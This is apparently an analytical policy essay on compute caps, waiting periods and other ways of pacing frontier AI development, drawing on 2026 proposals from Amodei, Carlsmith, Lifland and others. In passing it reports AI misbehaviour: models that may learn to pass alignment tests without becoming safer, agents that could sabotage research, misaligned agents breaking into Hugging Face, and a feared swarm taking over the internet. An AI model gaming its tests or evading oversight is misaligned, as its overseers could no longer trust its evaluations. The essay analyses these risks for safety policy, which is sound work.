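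An editorial in the state-run *Global Times* was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to say that pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The newspaper also speaks for an interested party, but that doesn't affect whether Xiang's complaint is valid. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised much the same issue, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if America wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its compute.

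Relations then warmed a little. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that after President Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a grander name than China used, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

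The dispute over technology continued during the talks. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions in October. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called on both countries to address the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

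So in public, at least, the American president was the one who rejected international rules. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the assumption that China would never agree to a limit. China has a ninth of America's compute, so it has good reason to praise cooperation, especially if that might loosen the chip controls, and it can call for human control of AI without committing to anything. No one can know whether China would accept a particular cap until someone offers it one.

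### What rivalry rules out

Rivalry is a strong reason for one company to reject a lasting compute limit that binds nobody else. The company would lose customers and influence while its rivals carried on, so the world would gain little time. Rivalry is a weaker reason to reject a short delay, since a company that leads by a few months can give up some of that lead. Anthropic's six-week training delay shows that a developer can do this by choice.

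A domestic limit removes the risk that one American company loses its lead to another, so the remaining risk is from China. That risk justifies an end date, a way to lift the limit quickly, better security and probably continued export controls. It also justifies opposing a low ceiling on America's chips, which would give up the nine-to-one advantage that gives America room to slow down, but it doesn't justify opposing every research cap. Amodei believes coordinated pacing could provide an extra year or two without sacrificing America's lead. If American progress slows by a given amount, China gains the same ground whether a compute cap or some other rule caused the delay. For someone who supports slowing down at home, China is therefore a reason to choose a different tool only if that tool slows China more or is easier to reverse.

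Fear of a rival is mostly an argument for an international limit, because the limit would bind the rival too. The serious doubt is whether each side could check the other's compliance. Rivalry still makes the terms hard to settle. If America and China could each use 15 percent of their compute for research, America would keep its ninefold advantage, and China would probably refuse. If both had to stay under the same absolute amount, America would give up its advantage entirely, and a president who expected to win the race might prefer to keep racing. A deal would have to fall between these terms. Export controls give America something to trade for a Chinese limit, but they also give China a reason to suspect that the limit is meant to keep it behind.

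## Is alignment research, not compute, what safety is waiting for?

Even if a compute limit bound every rival and inspectors enforced it, it would delay dangerous AI models without making any model safer. Researchers would have to use the delay to learn how to align such models. If they learned nothing, the world would face the same danger later, probably with more chips. Someone can therefore accept the whole case for limits and still think safety depends mainly on alignment research.

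### What to do with the extra time

Amodei thinks the people who called for a pause in 2023 never had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He writes that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

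Nobody has measured how much alignment work carries over from weak models to strong ones, but invented numbers show why it matters. If a tenth of the work on weak models still applies to dangerous ones, a 12-month pause yields 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 months of useful work. If four fifths applies, it yields 9.6. The pause is about as disruptive either way, so anyone who expects the public to tolerate only one should save it for later, when more of the work would carry over.

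This is a good argument about when to pause, but a weaker one against slowing the growth of compute, which OpenAI suggested the same year. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, each stage of growth would take twice as long, including the later stages when models are worth studying. Governments also take years to pass laws and train inspectors, so a limit that should take effect when models become informative must be proposed well before then.

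### Carlsmith on restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, has examined restraint more closely than most alignment-first authors. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) names three factors that safe development depends on. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. The developers' plans offer a lot on the first two, through alignment research and testing, while a compute limit is a form of capability restraint.

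Carlsmith has given most of his attention to safety progress, but he doesn't think it can replace restraint. Alignment work takes time even if AI does most of it. He argues that if humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, then people who reject slowing down have in effect chosen to die in those scenarios. He wants society at least to develop the ability to slow down, so that it can do so if the evidence becomes more worrying.

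Carlsmith also weighs the harm of delay. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a yearly risk of 0.1 percent that something other than AI destroys civilisation's future. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's delay means another year of exposure to them. He estimates that delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, which he thinks would be quite easy for years, though maybe not for decades. On this reasoning, the level of risk matters less than how fast alignment research lowers it, and a pause without alignment progress would be a mistake at almost any level of risk.

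Carlsmith describes compute as a significant source of leverage that weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He still guesses that a large coalition of countries could prevent anyone from building potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years if it tightened its compute rules over time. He thinks those first years would be the most valuable for alignment research anyway.

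His biggest practical worry, apart from algorithms, is that alignment research must continue during the slowdown and someone must approve the next step once it is safe. Within one country, a regulator can read each company's safety case in confidence. An international body would employ people from rival states, and the methods they learned about could help a secret project that the agreement was supposed to prevent. A treaty that stopped everything would avoid this problem, but it would also stop much of the research that the slowdown was meant to make time for.

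Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic. He fears that international restraint could concentrate power in one project or government, or cause democracies to lose their lead. His essay treats compute restriction as peripheral by the test used here, since he proposes no particular limit. But it only just meets that test, because Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who cares most about alignment, looked for a way to enforce a slowdown and settled on compute as the most promising place to start.

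Carlsmith also rejects the opposite extreme, which is to use a pause to make humans more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI favor this plan because they doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of it to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks a pause is likely to hold. If he is right about how long a pause can last, somebody has to make progress on alignment during it.

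### Compute overhang

Compute overhang may erase some of the delay a limit creates once the limit ends. In the earlier example, the largest training run could grow 16-fold when a two-year cap ended.

The size of that jump is itself a problem for alignment researchers. Without a cap, they might have studied a model with four times the compute and then one with 16 times. After the cap, a company could skip the smaller one. A failure that researchers could have found in the smaller model would then first appear in a much more capable one. Google DeepMind's technical safety plan relies on there being no large sudden jumps, and a badly designed cap could cause one.

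A cap might also give researchers a reason to look for radically more efficient methods, which could work even better with more compute once the cap was lifted. But developers already have plenty of reason to look for those methods, since anyone who found one could train a better model at the same price. A cap probably wouldn't increase that incentive enough to outweigh the loss of compute for experiments.

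A limit on research compute loses some of its effect more gradually. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of its compute going to capability research finishes 4.1 months late, but it would finish 7.5 months late if its stock of chips weren't growing. This growth recovers almost half of the delay because the slowed company has more chips when it reaches each later stage.

The overhang argument mainly concerns how to end a limit. Regulators could raise a cap in steps and require tests at each one, so that nobody skipped the intermediate models. Carlsmith warns against picturing a single pause after which the race resumes as before, and prefers restraint that still applies at every new level of capability. A ceiling on the number of chips would prevent most of the overhang, because companies would never install the extra hardware. The unused compute that worries alignment researchers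 would also let a country abandon a slowdown quickly.

### AI models as alignment researchers

Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow for the harder versions of the problem. If AI models could do the work, a month of delay might yield far more research than it does now. This gives alignment-first authors another reason to slow down late, once models can help, and possibly a reason to oppose any limit that would postpone those models.

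Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the most encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Each copy searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a smaller model for about half an hour on a single H200 chip, and used scores on safety tests to improve its next attempt.

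The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' other abilities. They also worked on a test that the AI researchers hadn't trained against, in longer automated audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that 28 experienced human researchers devised for the same tests, in up to eight hours, did worse. Giving the AI researchers human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

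These experiments used very little training compute. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so half an hour on one is roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest of the proposals that set a numerical limit, would leave runs thousands of times larger unrestricted. A training cap would therefore hardly have affected this research, as long as researchers could still use a model like Opus 4.8 to run it.

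Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests can already measure. They contrast these with problems that nobody can reliably score, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging". A model that passes the known tests may still be dangerous in ways no test covers.

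*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) develops this worry into an argument against a popular plan, in which AI agents do alignment experiments and build a safety case for the next generation of agents, which then take over more of the research. The paper argues that the plan could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent attempts sabotage. Where humans can't easily check the work, some errors will go unnoticed. Agents with the same weights and training data will also tend to make the same errors.

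Suppose each of five studies has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). If they share one blind spot, all five will miss it 20 percent of the time, and the fifth reassuring result adds nothing to the first. A company with thousands of automated researchers that share a blind spot could therefore produce a great deal of evidence that is worth little more than one study.

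A model that speeds up alignment experiments will probably speed up capability research too, and may do so before it can help with the conceptual questions in alignment. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes experiments, conceptual work such as deciding what to measure, and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. Experiments are the easiest to automate, but they need much the same skills as automated capability research. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it gives no checkable signal of progress.

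This weakens the case for racing to build better automated researchers. They help safety overall only if their owners give them enough safety work, and how much of it they can do depends on how much compute they get.

### Is a year or two enough?

Amodei and Lifland agree that alignment needs more time but disagree about how much. Amodei's hope that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk depends on alignment being fairly close. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with the research, a part of the companies' plans he calls "nebulous". America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the slowdown would probably have to be international.

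Nobody has a good way to settle that disagreement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests. In Carlsmith's terms, risk evaluation is weak, so a developer might not know whether its safety progress was sufficient.

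Good behaviour by current models doesn't settle the question either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

A METR review gives a more concrete example of the same gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but asked for no redactions.

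If models are safe mostly because they are weak, making them stronger removes the main reason to think they are safe. Amodei draws a similar lesson from the break-in at Hugging Face, arguing that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that a swarm capable of taking over the entire internet could be 6 to 12 months away.

The models may not stay weak for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, agreed in November that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly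 with scale. That is a reason for caution about large increases in compute, which Anthropic's safety policy does not limit.

### What Gan's model adds

Gan's model asks how far a company could get by giving more compute to safety research without slowing capability research at all. The company divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger at every later date:

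danger per month = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e⁻ˢ

State risk comes from each month that a model of a given capability is in use, because the model has repeated chances to cause harm. Step risk comes from each gain in capability, however fast the company makes it. Slowing down gives researchers more time to build knowledge before each step, but it also prolongs exposure to state risk. If H is the hazard summed over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ.

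The scenario begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. Gan uses the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's worked example and also tries 25 percent. Both figures are inputs, so the results show only what follows from assuming them.

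If customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, the best plan is to take compute from them and give safety research more of it early on, when the knowledge can protect against everything that follows. This cuts the total danger, H, by about half, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the milder case.

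This is good support for the view that safety needs research more than restraint. Letting the regulator also cut capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point. But a 51 percent chance of catastrophe is still appalling, and the model favours full speed less than that small difference suggests. Gan sets the model's safety productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. By assumption, then, a year's pause does more for safety than the extra research compute, although customers would wait longer for better models.

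Extra safety compute also has diminishing returns in the model. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If alignment research is limited by ideas or by good measurements, more chips might help even less.

Where safety compute should come from also depends on the company. Gan finds that if a company puts more than about 64 percent of its compute into research, customers lose less when safety compute is taken from capability research than when it is taken directly from them. Anthropic is above that threshold, according to its accounts, so Gan's model, which is built around the value of safety research, implies that Anthropic should cut capability research.

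### Does the bottleneck count against a limit?

More time and faster research can partly substitute for each other. To use invented numbers, suppose dangerous models are 18 months away, a limit would delay them by another 12, and automation could double the pace of alignment research. Measured in months of work at today's pace, researchers would complete 18 months of work with neither, 30 with the limit alone, 36 with automation alone and 60 with both. The limit would then determine whether alignment research finishes in time only if the work required is between 18 and 30 months without automation, or between 36 and 60 months with it.

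| Alignment work needed, at today's pace | Neither | Limit alone | Automation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Enough | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| 24 months | Too little | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| 48 months | Too little | Too little | Too little | Enough |
| 120 months | Too little | Too little | Too little | Too little |

The limit is unnecessary only if alignment is easy or automation works well enough on its own. If alignment needs ten years of work, this limit is too short, which is an argument for a longer one. Lifland's view is close to the bottom row. Amodei's talk of an extra year or two seems to fit one of the middle rows, where a delay could decide the outcome.

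A compute limit could still harm alignment research by taking away compute that researchers need. This is a fair objection to capping a company's total compute, and to any research cap that counts safety work. This fear underlies plans such as Bowman's *The Checklist*, which depend on a safety-minded company having large clusters. But the caps that the AI Futures Project and its members proposed in 2026 restrict capability research and leave safety research free to grow.

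A 15 percent cap on capability research might even give alignment researchers more compute. If the 6 percent safety share that Anthropic estimated for one week in July was typical of the first half of the year, compute for safety cost roughly $600 million in that period. The cap would have freed $7 billion or more, and a tenth of that would then have more than doubled the compute for safety. As AI takes over more of the research, compute increasingly determines how much alignment work a company can do, so how the company divides its compute becomes part of alignment policy.

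The harder objection is that a cap would delay models stronger than today's, which alignment researchers may need both to study and to use as assistants. That would be a strong reason to wait before imposing one if researchers could learn as little from current models as Amodei thinks they could from those of 2023. But he says current models are a gold mine, and automated researchers built on an existing model have already outdone experienced humans on some tasks. A company could learn a great deal from the models it has before it needed the next one.

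If alignment is the bottleneck, a compute cap should win more support when it spares safety research, as Larsen and Dean's does, and when models are worth studying, as Amodei says they now are. Someone who accepts Amodei's reasons for slowing down can still prefer another policy to a cap, but the need for alignment research no longer explains that preference.

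## When developers backed a slowdown in 2026, why did they choose other tools?

On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals to restrain AI progress, and both chose tools other than compute limits. Opposition to slowing down might explain why a developer left compute out of its earlier plans, but it doesn't explain why a developer that supports some kind of restraint would choose other tools.

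### Amodei's plan and his proposed law

Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. Hugging Face had been broken into, and AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were getting better at building their successors. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not want training or technical progress to stop.

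Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is to embed outside evaluators, for instance from METR, in every frontier developer, with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the process that trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic adopted it on its own.

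In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third step, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. A compute limit would fit easily into the second step as Amodei summarises it.

The November essay is more specific about tools and proposes five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is pacing.

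SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei's June proposals concerned models about to be launched publicly. In a passage Lifland quotes from the November essay, Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He asks for a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions.

Amodei's fifth principle would have a government slow development by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Lifland quotes the same wording, contrasts it with research compute caps, and says he and Amodei disagree about how promising such caps are. Amodei's rule depends on what a model can do and how well its developer has protected it, so a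 company that satisfied the government could use as much compute as it liked.

### How a waiting period slows research

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, Anthropic and its rivals have for years used models for routine jobs, such as making calculations on their chips more efficient or writing code to filter data. At the other end, a future model could build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor could then do the same. Amodei thinks this would be dangerous and wants a rule that stops companies before they get there.

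His rule is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone may use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's reasoning that even 14 days is enough to "prevent the tightest version of the RSI loop" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The wait also gives human researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to the next one.

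That second benefit is an advantage over a research compute cap, which would let a company use a new model to work on its successor immediately, though with fewer chips. A waiting period requires the company to hold the new model back but lets it run the previous one on every chip it owns.

A simple formula shows roughly how much time this costs. If research goes g times faster with the new model than with the old one, and the wait lasts d days, the company loses

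delay = d × (1 − 1/g)

Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each new model makes research 25 percent faster. A company that waits 75 days before using each one loses 15 days per model, because the work it does with the old model in that time would take 60 days with the new one. After four models it is 60 days behind. With a 14-day wait, it loses less than three days per model and is about 11 days behind after four. The delay would grow if later models sped up research more, which is also when a slowdown would be most useful.

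Amodei's wording applies the rule to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its model in many small steps might argue that no single step was significant, and use each version without waiting. An agency could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had completed the waiting period.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind said

Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on the limits and would need safeguards before each step up. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew and as people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so their reason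 for the limits doesn't depend on alignment failing.

A limit of this kind does not slow development until a model gets close to it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman and Brockman also consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their proposal therefore requires little of OpenAI today. It would also be hard to apply, since the human testers would have to measure how far a model had surpassed them. Compute is a much cruder measure of intelligence, but an auditor can count it.

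Reece adds that the two wrote about sharing the perplexity of each model, and that they clearly want Anthropic to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. Publishing it would help outsiders see how fast pre-training was improving, regardless of whether the cause was more compute or better methods, but it wouldn't restrict any company's chips.

Google DeepMind has said less on the subject. Fist and Khan, who work on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, list its former chief executive, Demis Hassabis, among the company leaders who have publicly suggested they would support managing the pace of AI. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounds more comfortable with the current speed. The Chinese news site ifeng cites a *Financial Times* report in which he attributed Gemini's recent gains and faster releases partly to progress in recursive self-improvement.

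Amodei says the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He cites the accord as support for inspection and doesn't say it limits compute.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came closest to proposing a compute limit when he suggested that Meta might move more of its compute from research to inference (Leicht, 2026, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*). Leicht notes that cynics would put this down to Meta being better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. Such a shift is also very different from a cap, because the company could reverse it at any time. Still, Zuckerberg's remark shows that a developer can discuss moving compute out of research without treating it as a threat to the business.

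### The 15 percent research cap

Larsen and Dean published their proposed 15 percent cap on capability research less than two weeks before Amodei's November essay. The cap would cover experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of this. It would also cover final training runs, so a company that wanted a bigger run would have to give up other research.

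Larsen and Dean also count the compute used to produce customer conversations if a company trains on those conversations or on paraphrases of them. Otherwise, a company could generate training data and call it customer service. In their example of a company before any slowdown, capability research takes 64 percent of compute directly, and customer traffic that feeds training brings the total to 66 percent.

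They also describe the same company after it has moved compute elsewhere. It still spends 20 percent on capabilities, so it would have to cut further to meet the proposed cap.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

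(The columns don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.) About 70% of the freed compute goes to customers. The rest is split fairly evenly between detecting misuse and research that does little to advance capabilities. This is a large change in what the company does, but it uses its chips as much as before.

Larsen and Dean expect the cap to cause a year's delay, which they think would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They think governments should use that year to set up something more durable. They published quickly because they considered the situation urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

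The loopholes that most worry Larsen and Dean are research on compute outside the audited system and capability work that the company has miscategorized. They point out that either can happen without anyone intending to deceive. For example, staff who want their project to continue have an incentive to see it as safety research. Larsen and Dean therefore want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company is doing neither, which should make its executives check more carefully.

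### Comparing the delays

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what Amodei's measures would achieve. The figures for the waiting periods and the training delay are medians, and the waiting-period figures in particular are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
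| The same | 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| The same | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| One training run postponed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| Research cap of 15 percent | About a year | An intelligence explosion |

The figure for the training delay is small compared with the six weeks Anthropic gave up because its researchers kept working, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they improved in the meantime. The main loss is that the finished model arrives later to help with research. By the formula above, if a model that speeds up research by 25 percent arrives 42 days late, research falls about eight days behind, and the better methods would recover some of that time. Lifland thinks the modelling slightly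 underestimates the delay.

The estimates for the longer waiting period are generous because Lifland assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which is stricter than Amodei's wording. The 14-day figures assume that a company follows the rule the whole time AI is taking over the work, but Anthropic has so far adopted the rule only as an experiment.

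The people who built the model also advocate research caps, and the cap comes out with by far the longest delay. That is a reason for caution, as is the fact that the rows of the table refer to different milestones. Gan's model offers a rough check. With research at about 48 percent of its former pace under the cap, work that would have taken eleven months takes about 23. A one-year delay is therefore plausible if an intelligence explosion is about a year away at full speed. If it is only five months away, the same cap buys little more than five months. (Growth in the company's total compute would shorten both delays.)

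In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) judge caps to be about as good as deployment lags, which are rules that keep new models out of research, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows work immediately while a lag has structural benefits over the longer term. If one were much easier to enact, they would push for that one. Because they don't claim that caps are far better, their estimates are harder to dismiss as advocacy, though other forecasters should still try to reproduce them.

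### Should the limit depend on danger?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking the internal use of new models to moving compute out of research. He favors such blocks mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. His position is close to Amodei's. Better algorithms don't weaken a limit on capability, and there are other good arguments for it.

A capability limit can spare harmless work. Larsen and Dean's cap counts anything that improves a model, whether it gets better at hacking or at translating poetry, while a capability limit could restrict hacking and leave translation alone. A capability limit also rewards companies for solving safety problems, because a developer that improves its safeguards is allowed to continue, whereas under a uniform cap the most careful company gets the same 15 percent as the most careless.

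A conditional limit may also be easier for sceptics to accept. Fist and Khan observe that some of the dispute over pacing comes from different predictions about how far AI can automate research. Someone who expects this automation to stall can agree to a rule that applies only if it doesn't, because they expect the rule never to take effect. They have less reason to accept a cap that starts in January 2027, since it would restrict development to prevent a danger they don't believe in.

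But the condition for slowing down and the method are separate choices. The Institute for Progress proposes setting capability thresholds for risky automated research. If developers exceeded one, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff into serving users, building new applications, or making further research safer. Amodei could adopt this proposal without giving up any of the arguments for capability limits.

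Westover begins his argument against safety cases with a thought experiment. He would not want to rely on a magic box alone, even if it always correctly predicted whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company that gets close to building a dangerous model has methods worth stealing, even if it never deploys the model. He compares relying on safety cases to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge, when the brakes might be weaker than the driver thinks.

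He also worries about how such a rule would affect behaviour. A promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard for others to believe, whereas a company that slows down now shows it is serious by giving something up. And if bad behaviour in a test can halt a company's work, the company has a reason to avoid tests where its model might behave badly, which would leave regulators knowing less about what the models could do.

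Some of these objections don't apply to Amodei's proposal. His fifth principle covers training as well as deployment and requires security to keep up with capability, so the risk of theft would count in the decision. The objection that regulators would start too late still applies, and so does Westover's complaint that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model. Westover mainly fears that auditors would approve weak cases. An honest auditor might instead refuse every application, and he lists a pause that lasts too long as a lesser problem.

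Lifland sees no way to avoid contested judgements about risk, given the state of the science. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts the companies' own weighing of risks and benefits even less. As a stopgap, Westover would have the government keep models out of AI research for six months after they are made, ban the use of any model made after January 2026 for that research, restrict research compute, or combine these measures. The industry's favourite tool, a waiting period, therefore also appeals to critics of the companies, though they want one more than twelve times as long as Anthropic's.

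### The politics of each tool

Leicht describes three kinds of pacing tools. Input limits restrict resources such as compute, safety gates are checks developers must pass before going further, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. In this scheme, the 15 percent cap is an input limit and Amodei's fifth principle is a safety gate. OpenAI's proposal is also close to a gate, since it requires safeguards at each step. Leicht thinks lasting restraint would need all three in sequence.

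Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. They can even appeal to people who dislike safety regulation. David Sacks, for example, is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, and Leicht reads his comments as suggesting that companies should put more compute into great products and less into a process they might not control. But input limits also seem fairly easy to game.

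If that is right, the developers passed over the tool with the widest political appeal. Leicht separates pacing from safety legislation, since someone could oppose detailed safety requirements and still want AI to move slowly enough for society to keep up. A cap suits such a person better than a safety gate because it doesn't require officials to judge anyone's alignment methods.

Leicht also expects politicians to act soon, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a good method by then, they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a developer, banning new models or requiring all compute to be used for serving customers, which would cap research compute at zero. A developer that dislikes caps might therefore do better to help design a moderate one than to ignore the subject.

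### What the choice says about motives

*Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Congress to put the same kind of brake on all of Anthropic's competitors. A law could apply a research cap to all of them just as easily, so fear of domestic rivals doesn't explain why he preferred other tools for his proposed law. Rivalry better explains the size of the steps Anthropic took alone. It chose 14 days for itself while recommending at least 60 for everyone.

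The episode also weakens the argument that compute limits are too hard to verify. A waiting period requires much the same checks as a research cap, and Amodei is willing to give outsiders employee-like access to carry them out.

Amodei's proposals give officials a great deal of discretion, so they don't look like an attempt to avoid accusations of regulatory capture either. But he did decline some protections that a company seeking capture would want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability.

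The commercial explanation is more plausible. Neither a waiting period nor a capability threshold limits how much compute a company may use for research. Larsen and Dean's cap would cut their example company's capability research by about three quarters. Anthropic's voluntary measures also take relatively little time. But the fifth principle could be very expensive, because a government could use it to stop a company's best model completely. A company that cared only about profit might accept that risk if it expected to pass the tests, or it might prefer a cap whose cost it could predict.

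Anthropic has a reason beyond money to want to stay ahead. Amodei believes the company can pull the industry towards better safety practices by example, and that this works best when it leads. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standard is still woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think it's worth drawing others into a race on capabilities as well as safety. Someone who shares Amodei's belief could sincerely prefer tools that leave a leader's research capacity intact, but a company that only wanted to keep its lead would prefer them too.

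The developers may also want a smaller slowdown than the advocates of caps do. Lifland wants a pause, which Amodei rejects. That could explain why Amodei would turn down a 15 percent cap, but regulators could set a milder one. In Gan's model, cutting research's share of compute from 64 to 50 percent would slow research by only about 12 percent. Amodei also had less than two weeks to consider Larsen and Dean's version, so its absence from his list is weaker evidence that he has firmly rejected it than it would be a year from now.

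His own aim, however, was more ambitious than a mild cap. In September he hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels. By Lifland's estimates, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would provide two to five months. Unless an agency made that period much longer, most of the extra time would have to come from the fifth principle, which would depend on officials being willing to keep blocking models for a year or more on evidence that experts still dispute.
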